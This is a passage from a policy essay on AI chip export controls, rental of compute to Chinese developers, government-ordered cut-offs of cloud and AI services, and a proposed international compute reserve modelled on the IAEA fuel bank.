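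The second requirement applies anywhere in the world, including Japan. It covers chips for a data centre that will supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. A Blackwell chip counts for roughly 36,000 units, so the threshold is about 330 chips. The developer's 500 chips would exceed it, INF Tech's 2,300 would be about seven times the threshold, and Datasection's 15,000 would be about 45 times.

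The seller needs this second licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. If the Malaysian company finds its Chinese tenant only after the chips arrive, the company, rather than the seller, must apply for the licence.

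BIS can still permit rentals under the licence requirement. It says it will consider applications case by case, so it could approve a rental on condition that the operator reports how the customer uses the machines. Data centres that already had such tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue renting to them. Under the rule, those that continue without one may face "future export restrictions". BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

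| Measure | Who needs a licence | For what | Who checks the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 and 2023 | The exporter | Shipping advanced chips to China or, from 2023, to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad | The exporter |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | The exporter, unless an exception applied | Chips for most countries; unpublished weights of the most advanced models | The exporter and authorised data-centre operators |
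| Remote Access Security Act (not law) | For BIS to decide | Use of controlled chips over a network | For BIS to decide |
| Interim final rule, November 2026 | The exporter, or later the data centre's owner or operator | Chips for large rentals to companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country; most chips for five added countries | The exporter and the data centre |

The rule's exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, may be difficult to enforce. BIS considers these systems harmless, and Chinese retail and social media companies run them on a large scale. But the same chips can also train a language model, and a provider often cannot tell from its billing records what a customer is using them for. Tencent, which owns China's largest messaging service, could plausibly claim the exemption for part of its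 rented capacity, and the provider would then need a way to check the rest.

The rule also adds up computing power only within one data centre or a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers. A customer that rented 300 Blackwell chips in each of ten unconnected data centres would have 3,000 chips without exceeding the limit at any site. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them to run finished models or carry out many smaller experiments.

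The rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on weights. The United States now asks who is renting before the work starts, but no longer specifically controls the export of the finished weights. If a rental is below the limit, or falls under a licence with no condition about downloads, the customer can download any model it has trained.

### The first effects

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that the company usually leaves about six months between major releases, but that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If the pace of development depended only on the number of chips, a doubling of the gap would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power was abroad. The real share could be quite different, since a company can give its best project priority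 over others. The estimate of a year or more is also a prediction from unnamed sources.

The same report said that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, in November but delayed it. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI instead released a smaller model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to look for such savings, so some of the delay may be temporary.

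The change quickly affected data centres in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries in the region, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. Other Asian operators approached American customers to replace the Chinese ones. On one index, the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19, within weeks of the end of October. A loss of Chinese demand could explain this, but one small price movement is weak evidence of it.

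According to Faisal, Nvidia also announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Such tracking makes selling chips somewhat more like renting them out, because the seller can still see where they are and whether they are running, though it may not be able to turn them off.

### The argument over renting to a rival

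Supporters of the restrictions argue that a chip ban that allows rental keeps the hardware from China but not the models trained on it, because a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. BIS said its rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipment. In the rule, BIS warns that models trained on rented chips could help to develop weapons, plan cyberattacks or spread disinformation.

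Defenders of rental reply that a company renting out compute learns more about its customers than one selling chips, and can stop the service. Heim and Egan argued this in 2023. Nvidia has made the narrower legal argument that the rules deliberately allowed cloud companies to build and operate outside the restricted countries. Others stress the competition for customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the diffusion rule would be a gift to China's AI industry, because countries in the middle group would look for another supplier. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar case for selling American technology widely.

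Rental could give the United States more visibility than resale, but without reporting, it provided little more information in practice. For three years, providers outside the United States had no general duty to tell the US government about Chinese customers, and the public learned of the INF Tech and Tencent arrangements from newspapers. The checks that Egan and Heim proposed would have produced records, but the Trump administration revoked the order meant to introduce them.

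The claim about leverage has better support. If Moonshot's expectation is roughly right, the United States can slow a leading Chinese developer that relies on rented machines by cutting off its access, which it could not do if the developer had never rented them. But carrying out the threat makes it less useful, because customers who lose access will look for chips that nobody can withdraw. The American suspension of new enrichment contracts in 1974 similarly sent business to European suppliers.

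Smith and Sacks were talking mostly about third countries, where their argument is strongest. A Malaysian or Brazilian company that cannot get American chips promptly may turn to a Chinese cloud provider. A Chinese developer, by contrast, already has strong reasons to use Chinese chips and rents Nvidia's because it finds them better or easier to get. Refusing to rent to it may increase Chinese chipmakers' income, which would help them improve. It would also leave the developer worse off in the meantime, and supporters of the rule value the time this gains.

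Refusal can also push customers towards smuggling, which leaves the supplier with no records and no way to switch the chips off. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips, far more than the roughly 17,000 in the INF Tech and Datasection cases. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the exports Taiwan records to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The gap shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not which chips they contain.

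Servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign that they contain AI chips. Some could be legal, since the US government was licensing sales of Nvidia's older H200 to China during 2026. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) had described the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal over which Huang briefly lost his job.

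The scarcer smuggled chips are, the more Chinese developers depend on rented ones and the more the rental rule will delay them. If smuggled chips are as plentiful as SemiAnalysis believes, the delay will be shorter than Moonshot's figure implies, and smuggling will replace some of the lost rental. How quickly Moonshot and Z.AI release their next models should give some indication of the rule's effect, but defences against distillation took effect at about the same time, and their effect will be hard to separate from that of losing chips.

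### American-run data centres in the Gulf

The United States has been much more willing to supply compute to the Gulf states. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus that they planned to expand to five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it. According to the US Commerce Department, American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them throughout the region. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first large project, Stargate UAE, which has a planned capacity of one gigawatt.

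The Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones so that chips would not leak to other countries, and to invest in data centres in the United States. The United States also kept control over the hardware, because exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to a group of countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The November 2026 rule restored that requirement when it repealed the diffusion rule.

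The American-operated campus in the Emirates would resemble Russia's Akkuyu plant in Turkey, where the supplier's staff also run sensitive equipment on the customer's territory. Ownership differs, because Rosatom owns Akkuyu, whereas an Emirati company is building the campus. The American operators would decide who can log in and could refuse a customer without asking G42. The Emirates would have the buildings and the power supply, and therefore a say in whether the machines run.

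The Gulf states are also buying chips for themselves. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Emirates renounced enrichment in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, but it has not promised to forgo AI chips. It can use American-run compute alongside its own hardware, much as states that build centrifuges can still use the IAEA's fuel bank.

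### China's draft controls on exporting AI

China is drafting a similar policy for its own technology. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a listed model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

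China would keep model weights where its officials could control them while continuing to sell access to the models, like a country that restricts exports of nuclear power stations but sells the electricity. The withdrawn American control on weights had a similar purpose. The November 2026 rule restricts remote use of chips but does not restrict the finished model.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so it could not recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded. Future open releases would go through a simpler licensing procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of the draft's aims was to prevent misuse.

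A Chinese developer that could not install its best model in Singapore or Frankfurt would have to serve foreign customers with chips in China that it also needs for training. Moonshot had already stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July because it lacked computing power. The American rule makes the shortage worse by limiting what such companies can rent abroad, so a Chinese offer of hosted access may depend on how many chips China can make or import.

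## Guaranteeing remote compute: cut-offs, domestic capacity and a shared reserve

The ability to stop a service at once appeals to suppliers and worries customers. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) say one advantage of cloud computing is that a donor can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. They also warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI systems, and that the states controlling them could then threaten to revoke access unless it adopted certain policies.

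Nuclear customers have more time to respond to a cut-off than compute customers do. A reactor that has just been refuelled can run for a year or more without another delivery. India's Tarapur plant kept running through the four years between the American law that endangered its fuel supply and the agreement for France to take over as supplier. A compute provider can cut off a rented machine in seconds by disabling a login. A government that runs hospital or tax systems on that machine cannot negotiate, go to court or find another supplier before the service ends.

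### Services that stopped

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To ensure it complied, the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. That night, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

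Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. It replied that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), and Anthropic restored the models the next day.

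Foreign customers lost the two models for almost 19 days, but few can have depended on them heavily. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, Anthropic had widened access to Mythos to 150 organisations worldwide in early June and released Fable 5 a few days later. Most users therefore lost the models after less than two weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure measures the model's reach, not the damage. Losing a model that had been part of public services for two years would have been far more serious.

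The political effect was larger. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that Washington had for the first time used what some called a "kill switch". The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the risk of relying on one partner for something as important as AI (techyes, 2026). The order also undercut the long-standing US position that remote use of software is not an export, because it used export controls to stop remote use.

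A company may also cut off a customer because of another government's sanctions. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned a refinery belonging to Nayara Energy, an Indian company in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 per cent. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara, which according to S&P Global owned about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data.

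Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. The court issued a notice on a Monday and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The refinery reduced its operations that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

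In another case, President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft confirmed the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official but said it had never suspended its services to the court. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. Americans who provide services to them risk up to twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), so suppliers have a reason to cut off more people than the law requires. The court's investigations continued, though Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted in the article, expects that sanctions on the whole institution would halt its work.

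These cases concern hosted models and office software. There is no record of a government suddenly ending a foreign state's rental of AI chips. The closest case is the US rule of November 2026, which gave existing rentals a 90-day grace period.

### Moving the machines home

Governments were already spending heavily on domestic computing before the June order. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes French support for the developer Mistral, and requests by Siam AI in Thailand and Naver in South Korea for state backing. After the order, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reported new calls for national AI in India and Europe.

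Some of this money buys less independence than it appears to. Microsoft announced about £23 billion of further investment in Britain in autumn 2025, including data centres. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told Parliament's Business and Trade Committee the following February that this infrastructure was "not on wheels" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). But an American company would still operate it and have to obey American orders. Milward also said that 1,800 of the roughly 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud were available from within the UK.

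Microsoft sells a version of its cloud that can run disconnected, but only for a limited time and for certain kinds of work. It also promises to defend its government customers in US courts. That promise would have been little help in June, since a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the order.

The ICC shows how slowly a customer can leave its suppliers. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. But OpenDesk does not replace the systems that the prosecutor's office uses to analyse and store evidence. The office signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract in 2022 with the Chicago company Relativity for the analysis software, and it stores evidence with a company in Boston.

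A nationally owned data centre would not have preserved access to Fable 5, because Anthropic held the weights. It could have run an open model instead, which is a fairly cheap fallback: the hardware to run Kimi K3 costs about $2.4 million. But training a competitive successor takes thousands of chips, which nearly every country would have to buy from the same foreign suppliers.

Milward defended accepting dependence by arguing that the countries that gain most from a new technology are often those that adopt it fastest, and that copying the infrastructure is very expensive. He also argued that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that buys its exports. Microsoft has an obvious interest in this view, but the first argument is sound for a country that would otherwise spend its budget on data centres and have little left for using them. Frazier added that complete national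 control would encourage an arms race and shift money from health or education to military uses.

The committee's members were unconvinced. The chair, Liam Byrne, asked who could be sure that the White House would not move from tariffs to suspending cloud services. Charlie Maynard said that Microsoft would do what Washington told it to "if push comes to shove". Four months later Anthropic complied with the US government's order within hours, although it thought the order was mistaken. The order also exposed a gap in Milward's second argument. The government was apparently responding to a security worry, not pressuring allies, and it accepted the loss of sales, so a customer can be cut off for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

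Even Frazier, who opposes full self-sufficiency, expects governments to find any dependence harder to defend as AI becomes more important to national power. The sensible amount of domestic capacity is probably enough to keep essential services running on an open model. Each chip beyond that protects less important work.

### What the sharing proposals guarantee

Dennis and colleagues discuss three ways to share computing power or models. States could pool machines, as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, and agree on who may use them. Donors could subsidise cloud rental for developers in poorer countries. Companies could also offer cheaper access to hosted models. Price is an obstacle. Dennis and colleagues estimate that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

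A subsidy makes a service affordable but does not secure access to it. Dennis and colleagues recognise this, and leave open what assurances the leading AI states and companies could offer. They see a similar tension in the NPT, which improved security but created lasting inequality.

Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues come closer to proposing an assurance of supply in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (2026). Four months before the June order, they warned that a few providers could withdraw access, and they asked the G7 group of rich democracies for "enforceable guarantees", including binding access rights and clauses requiring service to continue. They also proposed a shared cluster of chips, but for public-interest research rather than as a back-up. They did not explain which court or body would enforce the guarantees against a G7 government.

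Frazier suggests agreements with several levels of access, in which countries that accept more transparency receive more advanced technology. Sharing would be the default, and a state would have to justify withholding anything. But the agreements would include security exceptions, and the US government would presumably have invoked one in June.

Others say less about continuity of access. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. A panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* looked for lessons in GAVI, the international vaccine alliance.

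The proposals mostly leave revocation open, so the last column below is an inference from who would control the machines.

| Proposal | What the customer receives | What protects the service | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool (Dennis and colleagues) | Time on jointly funded machines | Agreed rules on access | The members or the host state |
| Cloud subsidy (same paper) | Cheaper rental | The donor's promise | The donor, the provider or the provider's government |
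| Hosted access (same paper) | Cheaper use of models | The developer's promise | The developer or its government |
| G7 guarantees (Bioni and colleagues) | Access to compute, data and models | Binding rights and continuity clauses | A supplier government that ignored them |
| Tiered agreements (Frazier) | More access for more transparency | Sharing as the default | A supplier state that claimed a security exception |

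### Rules for a compute reserve

None of these works designs a reserve for customers whose supplier has cut them off, so the design below is new. It starts from the rules of the IAEA's fuel bank and changes them where compute differs from uranium.

| Rule | IAEA fuel bank | Compute reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The IAEA | An international body |
| Host | Kazakhstan | Three states with a third of the chips each |
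| Trigger | Exceptional disruption and no other source | A government order or sanctions have stopped a service |
| Eligibility | Assessed on request | Assessed every year in advance |
| Permitted use | Fuel for the affected power plant | Running finished models for services listed beforehand |
| Time to deliver | Probably three months or more | One day |

Most of the changes are meant to speed up the response. If a customer had asked for help on 12 June under a 90-day procedure like the fuel bank's, the help would have arrived ten weeks after Anthropic restored its models. The reserve would therefore provide service before investigating. A customer that showed that a government measure had interrupted its supply would pay a deposit and receive 30 days of access. During that month, the reserve's director would check the claim and whether the customer could buy the service elsewhere. A customer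 that had made a false claim would lose its access and its deposit. The IAEA could not safely work this way, because it might never recover uranium it had delivered by mistake. A compute reserve can switch off the machines. That ability makes customers distrust rental, but it also lets the reserve respond quickly.

To be eligible, a state would have to identify the users of each listed service and accept checks on them. Sanctions by the UN Security Council would disqualify it, but sanctions by a single government or bloc would not, because a supplier could otherwise cause the disruption and also bar the customer from the reserve. Under this rule, India could have listed Nayara as an essential fuel supplier, though the European Union would surely have objected. The reserve could also admit international organisations such as the ICC.

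Listed services might include hospitals, tax collection and control of electricity grids. The reserve would load the models itself. To prevent large training runs, it would arrange its chips in groups of 64, each enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, with no fast links between groups. It would have to rely on open models. Anthropic could in theory deposit a copy of its weights, but the June order would have barred all foreigners from using it.

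Customers would have to keep encrypted copies of their data and software at the reserve and rehearse switching to it once a year. Nayara's complaint about its data illustrates the need for this preparation. Without it, a customer with access to chips would be like a country that receives enriched uranium but has no company to make it into fuel assemblies.

The host's veto is a harder problem for compute than for the fuel bank. Once a train carries the uranium out of Kazakhstan, the Kazakh government no longer controls it. Remote compute depends on the host's power grid and network cables for as long as the customer uses it, so the host must keep its promise throughout. The host agreement could copy Kazakhstan's ban on seizing the agency's property, and also bar the government from cutting the power or network or ordering staff to disable a login. With three sites, a host that broke the agreement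 would remove a third of the capacity.

The United States would have a second veto, through its export controls and the software updates that American chipmakers provide. The reserve would need American licences in advance for every eligible customer, similar to those Russia promised for its fuel reserve at Angarsk. It would also need an operator outside American jurisdiction, because an American one would have to obey an order like June's. Washington might agree, to keep customers who would otherwise look for non-American suppliers. But it would probably insist on excluding China and other embargoed countries, so the reserve would not help the states most likely to lose access.

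### The price of idle chips

Suppose the reserve rented 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at the November 2026 index price of $7.19 an hour. Keeping them idle for a year would cost:

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $7.19 = about $630 million

Buying the chips would be cheaper. The average server that reaches China through Indonesia and Malaysia costs $350,000 to $450,000. If each server holds eight chips, as is common, a chip costs about $50,000, and 10,000 chips cost $500 million. Replacing them every four years would cost $125 million a year. Electricity would add at most $17.5 million a year, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip and $100 per megawatt-hour. The reserve would also have to pay for buildings and staff.

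The $150 million pledged for the IAEA's fuel bank comes to about $9 million a year over the 17 years it was expected to last, not counting storage, which Kazakhstan pays for. The chips would cost about 14 times as much to own and 70 times as much to rent.

| | 10,000 chips, rented | 10,000 chips, bought | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $630 million | $125 million, plus running costs | About $9 million |
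| Left after ten years | Nothing | Chips of at most four years' age | The same uranium |

At these prices, renting out a chip would recover its purchase price in under ten months, which is suspiciously fast. Some of the servers in the trade figures may contain cheaper chips than the B300, and large customers with long contracts presumably pay less than the index price. But the high rents probably also reflect a shortage, and leaving 10,000 chips unused during a shortage would be politically difficult. Many companies would pay to use them immediately, whereas no one needs the uranium in Kazakhstan while the market is working.

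### Shares, second suppliers, notice and compensation

The reserve could instead buy the right to take over chips that are already in use. Operators would run other customers' work on them and stop it when the reserve needed the chips. Training runs suit this arrangement because they can be interrupted and resumed from a saved copy. Cloud companies already sell interruptible machine time at a discount.

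If we assume operators would charge a tenth of the rental price for this right, reserving 10,000 chips would cost $63 million a year. Using all of them for 19 days, the length of the June interruption, would cost another $33 million. The annual fee would be below the $125 million cost of replacing purchased chips if operators charged less than about 20 per cent of the rental price. The operators would also replace old chips at their own expense.

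Each operator would remain subject to its own government, so the reserve would have to spread its contracts over several countries. It would also still need the American licences. An operator might be slow to clear its machines for a small country if that meant interrupting its largest customer, so the contract would need regular tests and heavy penalties. Despite these weaknesses, reserved shares look clearly better than a warehouse of idle chips.

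A customer can partly protect itself by using several suppliers, as the Emirates did when it bought nuclear fuel services from six companies. In June, a customer that had already tested another company's model could have switched to it over the weekend. Two American suppliers would protect against an order aimed at one company, but not against an order to all American companies. Adding a Chinese supplier would reduce that danger, but it would also give a second government the power to interrupt part of the service.

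A contract can promise compensation for a cut-off, but the customer may not be able to collect it, because providers commonly exclude liability for obeying their own government. The government that ordered the cut-off would therefore have to pay, perhaps through an insurance fund that suppliers financed in advance. Having to pay would make a government consider the cost before giving the order, but the money would not keep a hospital's systems running, just as France's repayment of Iran's Eurodif loan did not supply any uranium.

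A notice period would cost the least and would give compute customers some of the time that nuclear customers get from the fuel already in their reactors. Suppliers will object that a customer could use the 90 days to finish and download a dangerous model, so they could promise notice only for running finished models and keep the right to stop training and downloads immediately. The November 2026 rule shows that the US government can allow 90 days even in a measure it justifies on security grounds.

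The June order is a harder case because the government was concerned about what people could do with a finished model. Any supplier state would want an exception for such emergencies. The exception could be limited to the model in question and require the state to publish its reason and let the provider offer an older model instead. Anthropic could offer its customers older models in June only because the order happened to cover two models and not the whole company.
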